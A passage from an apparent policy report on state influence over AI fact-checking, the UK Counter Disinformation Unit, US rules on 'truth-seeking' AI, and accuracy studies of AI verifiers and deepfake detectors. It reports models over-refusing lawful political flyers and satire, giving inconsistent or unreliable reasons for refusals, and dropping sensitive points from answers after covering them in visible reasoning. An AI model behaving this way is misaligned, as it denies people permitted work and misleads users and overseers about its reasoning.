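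Developers can also add refusal rules, either in the model's training or as a separate filter around it. When *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's programming interface on 646 sensitive topics, the interface sometimes returned only the error "Content Exists Risk". In other cases the model covered a sensitive point in its visible reasoning and then left it out of the answer. *GigaChat Family* (2025), by the Russian model's developers, lists a "censorship filter" in the model's interface, but describes it only as a guard against inappropriate content, which could mean swearing. Foreign users who download an open model and run it outside the developer's service avoid the separate filter, but the model keeps whatever the developers trained into it.

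The last route is the reference set, which matters most for AI verification tools. Even a neutral developer can come to rely on a government here, because state media are often free to read and, in some languages, little else is available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that they make up as much as 17.8 per cent of all web text in Uyghur. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when AI systems were asked about a country in its own language, 16.7 per cent of their citations of that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6 per cent when they were asked in English. Turkey's published dataset of verdicts relies on this route and on training, because Ankara cannot set refusal rules for foreign companies.

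### Separate systems of verified fact

Asmolov fears that national models will divide the world into separate systems of verification. Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", which means control over the models, data and computing within their borders. The BRICS countries called for sovereign national models in their 2024 and 2025 declarations, and the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If official fact-checkers relied on such models, each system would confirm its own state's account, and people in different countries would lose a shared set of facts to argue from.

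Bucha shows what this would look like, since the court that jailed Yashin, Alice's answers in Russian and a GFCN contributor who called the massacre a "scam" all agree. But the division Asmolov predicts already exists within individual models built in democracies. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The models leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries whose people view Russia more favourably and whose governments give Ukraine less support. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 countries, where ChatGPT and Claude tended to describe a government more favourably in the national language if the country's press was less free.

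Western models also refuse to help some critics. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, asked ten models, most of them American, for protest flyers and satirical verses about leaders and governments in ten places. It sent the requests in English from Australia. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that punish criticism, such as China, Thailand and Turkey, and 14 per cent of requests about places that do not punish it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 and 0 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Some of the Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek figures differ between the report's text and its tables, so the ranking of those models is uncertain.

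Local law can't be the whole explanation, because the models also refused unusually often about Taiwan, which is free. Sometimes a model refused by citing a rule against criticising any world leader, then wrote the flyer about Trump. The Board warns that models' explanations of their refusals are unreliable, and it could not establish the cause. Some refusals may come from a developer's worry about putting protesters at risk, but they still leave a Thai exile in Sydney without a flyer.

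These findings weaken the part of Asmolov's argument that depends on national models. A company in a free country can spread a censored account by accident, and a national model can resist one, as the Russian-oriented model in *Friend or Foe?* did. Democracies also attach political conditions to AI, as the American government does with its neutrality rules for the models it buys. The argument still holds where users lose access to alternatives. Someone who distrusts an American model's answer in Chinese can ask again in English or try a competitor, and Pan and Xu found that a model's origin made far more difference than the language of the question. Moscow's planned ban would remove several models, and a Russian who could use only approved ones would have no such check. A new Latvian or Ukrainian model doesn't create this problem, because it adds a source.

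Asmolov would like AI to present competing accounts and separate what is established from what is disputed, instead of issuing verdicts. He accepts that this idea is largely untested. It would help with questions like what each side wants from peace talks. For questions about the Bucha killings, the tool would need a minimum standard of evidence, like the imagined chatbot in the Malaysian bribery case. Otherwise, any government could make a documented crime seem disputed by denying it.

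## Britain and the United States: monitoring units and rules for truthful AI

Neither Britain nor the United States lets a minister declare a post false and order its author to say so. Newspapers in both countries can contradict the government without fearing a fake-news charge. In 2023 Britain made it an offence to send a message one knows to be false in order to cause real harm, but recognised news publishers are exempt and a court decides each case. Officials in both countries mostly influence what counts as true by telling platforms that a post breaks the platforms' own rules, or by setting conditions for the AI models they buy.

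### How the British unit handled a post

The Counter Disinformation Unit began work in 2019 in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and grew during the pandemic. In early 2020 the government claimed to be handling 70 incidents a week, according to PoliticsHome's *Government refuses to give information about its counterdisinformation unit*. In February 2023 the unit moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024) recounts that the government renamed it the National Security Online Information Team that November, after accusations that it had suppressed free speech.

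The unit worked from public posts. Private contractors did some of the work, searching Twitter for posts that seemed to break Twitter's rules and passing them to officials. One contractor, the British company Logically, combined AI software with human analysts and won contracts worth more than £1 million.

An internal policy by the Counter Disinformation Unit (2025), disclosed through the public inquiry into Covid-19, sets out the next steps. An analyst enters the post in a tracker and describes the claim without naming its author. The analyst then notes which of the platform's rules the post breaks, how far it has spread, whether it might be a legitimate opinion and whether it is false, along with any fact-checks. The policy's worked example is a claim that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha. If an official, whose title is blacked out in the published copy, approves, the unit sends the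 platform a link and little else.

The UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, published in June 2023, lists two tests for referring a post to a platform. The post must pose a demonstrable risk to public health, public safety or national security, and officials must judge that it breaches the platform's terms. The platform then decides whether to act, and no law requires it to.

Twitter made its own decisions about the unit's reports and judged that only 42 per cent concerned posts that broke its rules, according to Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). A large company therefore felt free to reject the government's reports, which Indian platforms do at the risk of losing their legal protection. But by Twitter's reckoning, the officials had also misapplied their own second test more often than not, at a time when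 Twitter's rules on Covid-19 were broad.

A referral still carries more weight than an ordinary user's complaint. The unit had "trusted flagger" status and regular contact with platform staff. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, cites a finding by Meta's Oversight Board that Meta was much more likely to act on requests from state bodies without question. TikTok's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) lists its work with the unit among its procedures for countering vaccine misinformation.

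The most serious objection is that the unit can ask platforms to remove posts that no court could ban, because platforms' own terms forbid many lawful posts. While debating the Online Safety Act, Parliament decided against regulating posts that are legal but harmful. Officials say they are only holding companies to promises made to users, which is fair when the promise is clear. But a rule against "harmful misinformation" is vague, and a government department is offering the company its own interpretation of it.

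### What the records contained

Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (January 2023) set out what the group had obtained through scores of freedom-of-information requests. Dozens of people in public life had also made subject access requests, which oblige an organisation to hand over the data it holds on the person asking. The material came from several bodies with different roles. The Rapid Response Unit, in the Cabinet Office, summarised media and online coverage for the rest of government.

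| Person | What the person had said or done | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| David Davis, Conservative MP | Argued that vaccine passports were discriminatory and gave a false sense of security | Rapid Response Unit |
| Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester | Opposed local lockdowns | Rapid Response Unit |
| Carl Heneghan, Oxford professor | Questioned in *The Spectator* whether the limit of six people at a gathering was arbitrary | Rapid Response Unit |
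| Alexandre de Figueiredo, researcher on vaccine confidence | Argued that vaccinating children en masse carried risks, including to public confidence | A contractor to the Counter Disinformation Unit |
| Mark Johnson, Big Brother Watch campaigner | Shared a petition from the House of Commons website | Logically, in a report on Covid "Mis/Disinformation" |

The records also include comments by Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, so they cover two men who have since become prime minister. According to the Law Gazette, Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, is in them too. Baroness Chakrabarti, a former head of the civil-liberties group Liberty, told the House of Lords that she was also in the records "goodness knows why", according to STV News' *UK Government defends ‘Orwellian-sounding’ Counter-Disinformation Unit*.

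The government describes the Rapid Response Unit as "a digital cuttings service". That is a plausible defence for most of the entries on politicians, since any press office collects criticism of its minister. It is weaker where the government acted on what the unit collected. In November 2020 the unit alerted the health department to a *Daily Mail* article that questioned official Covid-19 modelling, because its claims "could affect compliance" with the restrictions. No one had yet published a verdict on the article's accuracy. The department then called the article misleading in a tweet, which it deleted after a row.

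The fact sheet also wrongly states that the Rapid Response Unit never had any contact with social media companies. Big Brother Watch published an email of 10 April 2020 in which a member of the unit asked Facebook to "urgently" delete a courier's post that mentioned delivering Covid-19 tests the next morning. It was one of at least six such requests that month. There may have been a good security reason to hide the delivery, but the request was apparently not about false information.

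A whistleblower from the army's 77th Brigade, which conducts information warfare, said that troops had also monitored the British public, despite generals' assurances that they had not. Soldiers gathered citizens' tweets about the pandemic and passed them to the Cabinet Office. One daily report survives, but government files no longer contain months of correspondence between the brigade and the Cabinet Office.

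### The government's answer and those who checked it

The British government says the Counter Disinformation Unit has never monitored individuals, does not monitor political debate and does not refer content by journalists, politicians or parties to platforms. It says the unit studies "narratives" and comes across names by accident. It also says that over 95 per cent of the unit's referrals since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine have concerned state-backed disinformation, including Russian embassy accounts' denials of the Bucha massacre.

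The evidence supports some of this. Big Brother Watch published no evidence that a platform removed a post by an MP or a professor at the unit's request, and Paul Scully, then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that he knew of no such removal for MPs of the two main parties. A search for "children" and "vaccine" will also return posts by a vaccine researcher whom nobody targeted. But a contractor filed a petition on Parliament's own website under misinformation, although such a petition is political debate by any ordinary meaning.

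The written rules are stricter than the practice shown in the records. Analysts may not use people's names as search terms, follow a private person's activity or refer posts by journalists, parties or elected officials. But the policy refers to DSIT, which took over the unit only in 2023, so this version is not evidence of what staff were told during the pandemic. Big Brother Watch also objects to exempting some groups from referral, asking why journalists and MPs need protection if referrals are harmless. The exemption protects the people whose silencing would do most damage to public debate, but not, for example, a nurse who posts about a hospital.

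Several bodies have looked at the unit, but none in depth. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, made enquiries after a newspaper report. Its closing letter noted that the unit had a privacy notice, a compliance policy and a contract with its supplier, and the ICO dropped the matter based on the department's own account (ICO, 2023). The ICO (2024) later confirmed that it had never opened a full investigation. The government also refused to let Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, cover the unit.

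MPs were more troubled. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Trusted voices* (2024) raised concerns about the unit's transparency, accountability and "the appropriateness of its reach", and recommended an independent review within twelve months. Three months after the report, a general election brought in a new government.

The Covid-19 Inquiry reported on the unit's work in spring 2026. In *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*, on the GB News website, Starkey (2026) quotes the Inquiry as finding the work "lawful, necessary and proportionate". Accounts differ on whether the Inquiry was judging the unit's work or stating a condition that such work must meet. In *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance*, Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that the report left out its evidence about the monitoring of academics and journalists. An endorsement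 that did not address this evidence would do little to answer critics' main concern.

### How many posts, and who can find out

For years ministers refused to say how often the unit contacted platforms. By June 2023 MPs had asked 19 times, and the department had rejected 19 of Big Brother Watch's 20 freedom-of-information requests about the unit. In January 2025, in reply to a new request, the department disclosed that the unit had made 180 referrals in 2024. It released the figure for June 2024, the month before the general election, only after the requester complained to the regulator, the ICO. That figure was ten, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025). Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) reports that referrals had fallen by 95 per cent since the group's first report.

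These totals are small. Indian agencies sent platforms that many web addresses about every two hours in the spring and summer of 2026. The totals cover only formal referrals and don't show which posts officials chose or how many were removed. When the same requester asked for the contractor's reports on the election from one week in June 2024, the department had already deleted all but one under its retention rules.

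In April 2026 Sir John Whittingdale, a former minister in the unit's old department, asked how many posts the unit had flagged in the past year and what share the platforms had removed (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, declined to answer, saying the figures might help hostile states. The department had released the total for 2024 more than a year earlier, which weakens that argument. Whittingdale suggested a regular report to Parliament on the kinds of material involved, and Narayan offered to write to the committee and brief it.

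At the same session, Talitha Rowland, a senior official, gave the clearest account yet of the present team's work. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, disinformation fed riots in several English towns. Rowland said the team had watched for stories that were spreading, many of them lawful, and reported posts that broke platforms' terms. It had also warned companies about stories that had not yet reached their platforms. Her officials were meeting platforms weekly in the run-up to the 2026 elections.

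Southport is the strongest argument for such a team, because false rumours helped put people in danger within hours and a court order would have come too late. But when the team warns a company about a whole story, the company has to decide which posts belong to it, and if it automates that decision, it may also catch people who are asking whether the rumour is true.

In most of its questions, the committee pushed the government to do more. An earlier report, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy*, calls for a National Counter Disinformation Centre, citing bodies in Sweden, Ukraine and France. The MPs' main example was a network of Iranian bots posing as Scottish nationalists, and monitoring that is much easier to justify than monitoring a sceptical professor. Narayan thought that better laws and enforcement mattered more than a new institution.

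### Software that can change its subject

DSIT's team now uses a contractor, Crisp Thinking, to help analyse social media. The department has also been building an AI monitoring system, the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform. DSIT's *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023) describes a prototype that collects public posts so that analysts can follow false stories, see what is amplifying them and spot attempts at manipulation. The platform usually keeps personal data, which may incidentally include political opinions, for three months. DSIT states that it makes no automated decisions about people.

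Faculty, a British AI company, has a £2.3 million contract to build the software, which will also detect deepfakes, according to a *Daily Telegraph* report. Attenborough (2025) reprinted the report for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, in *Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media*. Early testing focused on foreign influence on elections. According to an internal summary, the tool can "be pivoted to focus on any priority area". Another document describes analysts using it to find "the most concerning posts" and pass them to colleagues who may act.

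The minister Clark (2025) said in *Internet*, a written answer to Parliament, that the platform covers only risks to national security and public safety and "is not used to restrict freedom of expression". That may be accurate today, but the limit comes from ministers' instructions, which a later minister can change without a vote. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change because the department withheld the platform's discovery report and operating model in full, according to DSIT's *The Counter Disinformation Data Project* (2024).

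None of the published documents describes software that decides whether a claim is true. But the platform does make the older problem of mislabelled posts bigger. In 2021 a contractor's analyst could mislabel a few hundred tweets, whereas a classifier built on the same definition of misinformation could mislabel every post on the subject.

Narayan also told the MPs about a taskforce on labelling AI-made content, which he expected to report in the autumn. He hoped labels would help people tell "appropriate and authoritative" information from synthetic content, but content can be both.

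### The American board that lasted four months

On 27 April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed that it had set up a Disinformation Governance Board. The board was meant to coordinate how the department's agencies dealt with false information about subjects such as migrant smuggling and Russian influence, and to protect free speech while they did so. It had no power to give orders.

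The announcement explained almost none of this. Republicans called the board a "Ministry of Truth" and attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, over her past statements. She also received threats. The department suspended the board after three weeks, and she resigned. That summer an advisory council concluded that the board was unnecessary, and on 24 August the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, abolished it.

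The board's defenders believed that a disinformation campaign had brought down a harmless committee. It may well have been harmless, but its critics had some grounds for suspicion. In June two Republican senators published internal papers from a whistleblower, including notes for a meeting at which a department official was to discuss cooperation with Twitter. The board was the part of the system that people could see, and after it closed the department's agencies kept their existing work on disinformation, along with any contacts they had with platforms.

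### Murthy v. Missouri

Some of those contacts led to a case that reached the Supreme Court. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials, alleging that the White House, the Surgeon General, the FBI and other agencies had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Emails showed White House staff berating Facebook for not doing enough. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts. An appeals court narrowed that order, and the Supreme Court suspended it.

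On 26 June 2024 the court threw the case out by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that each plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular restriction on a particular platform to pressure from a particular official. The platforms had their own reasons for restricting Covid-19 posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show that they were likely to be injured in the same way again.

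Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to showing a link to government pressure, because Facebook had restricted her pages while the White House was pressing it about similar material. Barrett still found most of the links tenuous. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Hines had proved enough and that the officials' conduct was a subtle but dangerous form of coercion.

The majority had a sound reason for caution. Companies moderate millions of posts, and if any official email were enough for a lawsuit, a health agency could hardly tell a platform that a supposed cure is poisonous. But the proof Barrett required is in the government's and the company's private messages, which a user can normally see only after a lawsuit has begun.

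The legal principle is not in much doubt. Four weeks earlier, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the court had held unanimously that officials may criticise and persuade but may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Missouri's case went back to the lower courts and ended in March 2026 with a settlement in which several agencies agreed not to threaten platforms into removing lawful posts.

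### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of sale

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately ordered federal officials not to abridge lawful speech. That April the National Science Foundation cancelled dozens of grants for research on misinformation, and pressure from the White House has made the word politically charged, according to Full Fact (2025). The administration then addressed truthfulness as a buyer of AI.

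An executive order of 23 July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not twist its answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

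In December 2025 the White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and must write the principles into new contracts. Agencies ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable-use policy, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. For some uses they can also ask about system prompts, content filters and tests for bias, but the guidance discourages them from demanding secrets such as a model's weights. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

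That March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that went further. It would have barred a supplier's AI from refusing federal users' requests on the basis of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

#### The case against

Critics accept the order's calls for accuracy and for admitting uncertainty, but object that it has already settled some contested questions. Its preamble treats unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the ideology the order is meant to keep out. If a civil servant asks a model whether racism affects American policing, a truthful answer would report large racial disparities, explain how researchers disagree about the causes and describe the theory of systemic racism. An official who ultimately answers to the president would decide whether that answer is truth-seeking or dogma. A supplier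 with a contract at stake may train its model to avoid the subject.

The American order may also affect people outside government. Keeping two versions of a large model is expensive, so a company might adjust the one that everybody uses, and customers would not see that decision. China's content rules, by contrast, apply directly to every public chatbot.

#### The buyer's reply

Governments routinely set requirements for what they buy, and a department that wants a reliable research assistant may reject one that distorts history. The complaint behind the order also had a real basis. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it had produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately, and it lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality rule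 by disclosing their instructions to the model.

Under American law, this reply holds only up to a point. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for in a programme against AIDS, but could not make the groups it funded adopt its opinion on prostitution as their own. By that reasoning, the government can probably set conditions on the assistant a federal office uses, but probably cannot dictate what the company's model tells the public. Changing the instructions for the federal version is therefore permitted. Retraining the model that the federal and public versions share is harder to classify, particularly if the company does it voluntarily as a precaution.

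A dispute over a different contract term tested how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The president told all agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures, finding that they probably punished the company for its public stance. The government could have taken its business elsewhere, but the judge objected to the additional punishment. Other suppliers may still decide that it isn't worth arguing with the government over what their models present as true.

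### Influence without an order

The American purchasing rules are at least public, but AI companies also face less formal pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey's office treated the ranking, which is an opinion, as possible deception of consumers. Missouri had earlier gone to the Supreme Court to stop federal officials from pressuring social media platforms.

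People affected by informal pressure usually lose less than they would in Russia or Turkey, where the penalty can be years in prison, but they also have less to contest. A Singaporean who receives a correction order knows which minister issued it, what the minister objects to and how to appeal. India's orders are secret, but a judge can ask to see them. A British user whose post disappears after a referral gets a notice from the platform that cites the platform's rules. If the user complains, the company may truthfully answer that the decision was its own.

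Big Brother Watch took legal advice on challenging the British team's policy and concluded that, without a person known to be affected, the chances of winning were "low to none". The difficulty is similar to the one in *Murthy*, but a British claimant may not even know that officials were involved. A sensible privacy rule makes the problem worse, because the team now keeps as little personal data as it can and deletes its trackers' links after about two years. A person who asks whether officials referred a post may therefore be told, truthfully, that there is no record.

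Officials sometimes publicly disclose their pressure on companies. In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that the Justice Department had demanded the removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had complied. The developer sued two months later and could quote her announcement. A user of a federal chatbot has no such announcement to cite when an answer leaves something out. In Britain, the people who learned that they were in the monitoring units' files were mostly public figures who had asked.

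## How accurate AI verification is and whom its errors hit

Governments rarely publish error rates for their fact-checking software, and nobody seems to have tested Malaysia's Aifa independently. Researchers have tested similar tools built by companies and universities, and their accuracy has varied widely. Much of the variation depends on whether the answer was already online and how closely the test material resembled what people post.

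### Language models judging claims

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on about 6,100 claims, using its six grades from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They tested the models with and without summaries of PolitiFact articles and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model gets a high score only if it finds most of the claims that deserve a grade and rarely gives that grade to others. Standard models with neither web search nor summaries scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, and the best models reached about 0.9 with the summaries.

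That last figure is less impressive than it looks because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The software put the right summary among its top three results 96 per cent of the time, so a model could do well by finding the ruling and copying it. Search gave a similar advantage, since the GPT models with search linked to PolitiFact's article in almost half of their answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model will repeat the judgement of whoever compiled its reference set. That helps readers if the compiler is a careful fact-checker, but a model would repeat a ministry's judgements just as well.

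Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with live web search, judge recent American political headlines. It gave the right verdict between 80 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on its setup and whether the headline was true. But the researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbot to consult such sites where possible, so here too the answer was often online.

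An authority most needs help with claims that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues did not test the models on breaking news and warn that they may do worse on it. There is less evidence from live events, and it is not encouraging. In June 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to check footage from the war between Israel and Iran, while AI-made videos of strikes and old war footage were circulating. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined the answers. Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that they were inaccurate and contradicted one another. The company has replaced that version of Grok, but a newer model also has little information to draw on in the first hours of an attack.

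*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. All five misjudged factual-sounding claims more often than opinions. GPT-4o was the most accurate but declined to classify 43 per cent of the claims. Declining is often the right response to a claim without evidence, but an authority that accepts only "true" or "false" forces the model to guess.

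### Chatbots and note-writers on social platforms

X users can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and the chatbot Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!* that in a later version of the study, with 188 posts and three hired professionals, Grok agreed with the professionals 57.9 per cent of the time and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time.

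By that measure Grok is about as good as another fact-checker. The low human figure also means that these posts often have no agreed right answer, so a company that advertises 95 per cent accuracy on such material has probably tested its tool on something easier. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both judged, gave opposite ratings to 13.6 per cent, and disagreed only partly on the rest.

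Readers usually can't check the answers. Wack and Warren examined Grok's replies from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4 per cent named or linked to a source. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

The best field evidence for AI checking comes from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write short corrections. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested an AI writer that published 1,614 notes over three months from November 2025, and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Raters also described them as less opinionated and better sourced.

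This success depended on limiting the software to posts that enough users had flagged and having it write nothing when it judged the evidence too weak. The raters judged whether a note was helpful, which is not quite the same as accurate. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

### Detectors of synthetic media outside the laboratory

How often an AI image detector mistakes genuine photos for fakes depends on the threshold chosen for reporting a fake. In *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve detectors, eleven of them published methods and one a variant of their own, on genuine smartphone photos. Eleven of the detectors judged 9,115 photos, and a much slower one judged only 738. When the researchers set the thresholds using older synthetic images, several detectors wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the photos or fewer. When they used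 images from modern generators instead, the detectors wrongly flagged between 17 and 91 per cent.

Changing the threshold could not make the tools accurate, because none of them separated modern fakes from real pictures well. Given one fake and one real image, the best detector picked out the fake about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the threshold was set so that 5 per cent of real images were wrongly flagged as fake, no detector caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes.

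Von Stryk and Keuper drew their photos from a pool of 935,399, in which the most common models were iPhones from roughly 2011 to 2017. Newer phones use AI to merge exposures and remove blur, which may make detectors even more likely to flag their photos as AI-generated. Von Stryk and Keuper could not test this, because the pool contained only 212 photos from phones known to have come out in 2021 or later.

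Detectors also lose accuracy on real-world video. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. They report that detectors with 99 per cent accuracy on a standard laboratory set fell to 68.2 per cent on real-world deepfakes. Uploaded videos carry subtitles, stickers, watermarks, beauty filters and scrolling comments, which the laboratory sets mostly lack. Protest footage picks up the same additions as it passes through several accounts.

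Commercial detectors do better. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of them on media that users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The best reached 78 per cent accuracy on video, 89 per cent on audio and 82 per cent on images, below the 90 per cent or more that the researchers expected of trained human analysts. Those scores are two years old, and both the detectors and the fakes have changed since. The image results still show what a cautious setting can do, since 99 per cent of the images that the best tool flagged were fake, although it missed 29 per cent of the fakes.

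### Languages other than English

Most of these tests used English, but an official tool in Turkey, India or Malaysia would have to work largely in other languages. Saju and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) examined software that matches new posts with earlier rulings, and found that most models often did worse when the input was not in English. Chandra and colleagues' retrained detectors were about 7 percentage points less accurate on audio in other languages than on audio in English.

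Poor evidence widens the accuracy gap between languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models on 190 claims in each of four languages after deliberately damaging the articles the models consulted. Accuracy fell further in Greek and Romanian than in the languages with more training text. Translating the material into English recovered part of the loss. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of the field, also notes that models often judge a claim better after translation.

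The two models in that test were small, and leading models probably do better. But a government that wants to keep its data on its own servers may well choose a small model. Translation also tends to lose slang, irony and coded phrases, which people use more when they are afraid to criticise officials openly. Speakers of minority languages are therefore likely to receive more wrong verdicts, and they often have fewer independent news outlets to correct the errors.

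### What wrong verdicts do to readers

Wrong labels matter more if they influence readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, an earlier experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024), tested whether they do on 2,159 Americans. Each participant saw 40 real-world political headlines, half of them true, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw only the headlines.

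The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Showing everyone the AI verdicts lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly because more people believed the true headlines.

ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but did much worse on the 20 true ones. It confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Readers' belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by almost 13 points. Their belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because they took its uncertainty as a sign that the headlines might be true.

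Later trials with better chatbots found that they do help. In two experiments by He and colleagues, 705 participants rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale before and after questioning the GPT-5.1 chatbot. Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction by between 0.8 and 1.1 points. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by less than half a point. A government tool that wrongly debunks an accurate report can therefore do more damage than one that wrongly confirms a rumour, at least among the people who use it.

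Answers of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in one experiment and raised it by 0.19 points in the other. An honest "unverifiable" is still better than a wrong "false", but readers may not treat it as neutral.

Renault and his co-authors tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found effects about as large as those of professional fact-checks. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when told that Grok had written the verdict, but not when told it was Perplexity. A verdict under a ministry's name might divide people in the same way, but the researchers did not test one.

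People who use chatbots to check news may also become worse at judging it themselves. In a month-long MIT Media Lab study summarised by EU DisinfoLab, participants judged news 21 per cent more accurately while they argued with a chatbot. By the fourth week, they scored 15.3 per cent below their starting score without it. This is one study, but it suggests that heavy users of an official chatbot might become less able to notice its mistakes.

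### When almost every post is true

Accuracy figures mislead when a tool scans all posts, because false posts are rare. Suppose a ministry's software checks 10 million posts, of which 0.5 per cent are false, and classifies 95 per cent of both true and false posts correctly. It catches 47,500 of the 50,000 false posts, but it also wrongly flags 497,500 of the 9.95 million true ones. Only about 9 per cent of the posts it flags are false.

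At 99 per cent accuracy, the software still flags two true posts for every false one. The last two rows of the table show the results when it checks only posts that users have reported.

| What the tool checks | Accuracy | False posts caught | True posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million posts | 95% | 47,500 | 497,500 | 9% |
| All 10 million posts | 99% | 49,500 | 99,500 | 33% |
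| 40,000 reported posts, half of them false | 95% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| The same, plus 200,000 reports against true posts | 95% | 19,000 | 11,000 | 63% |

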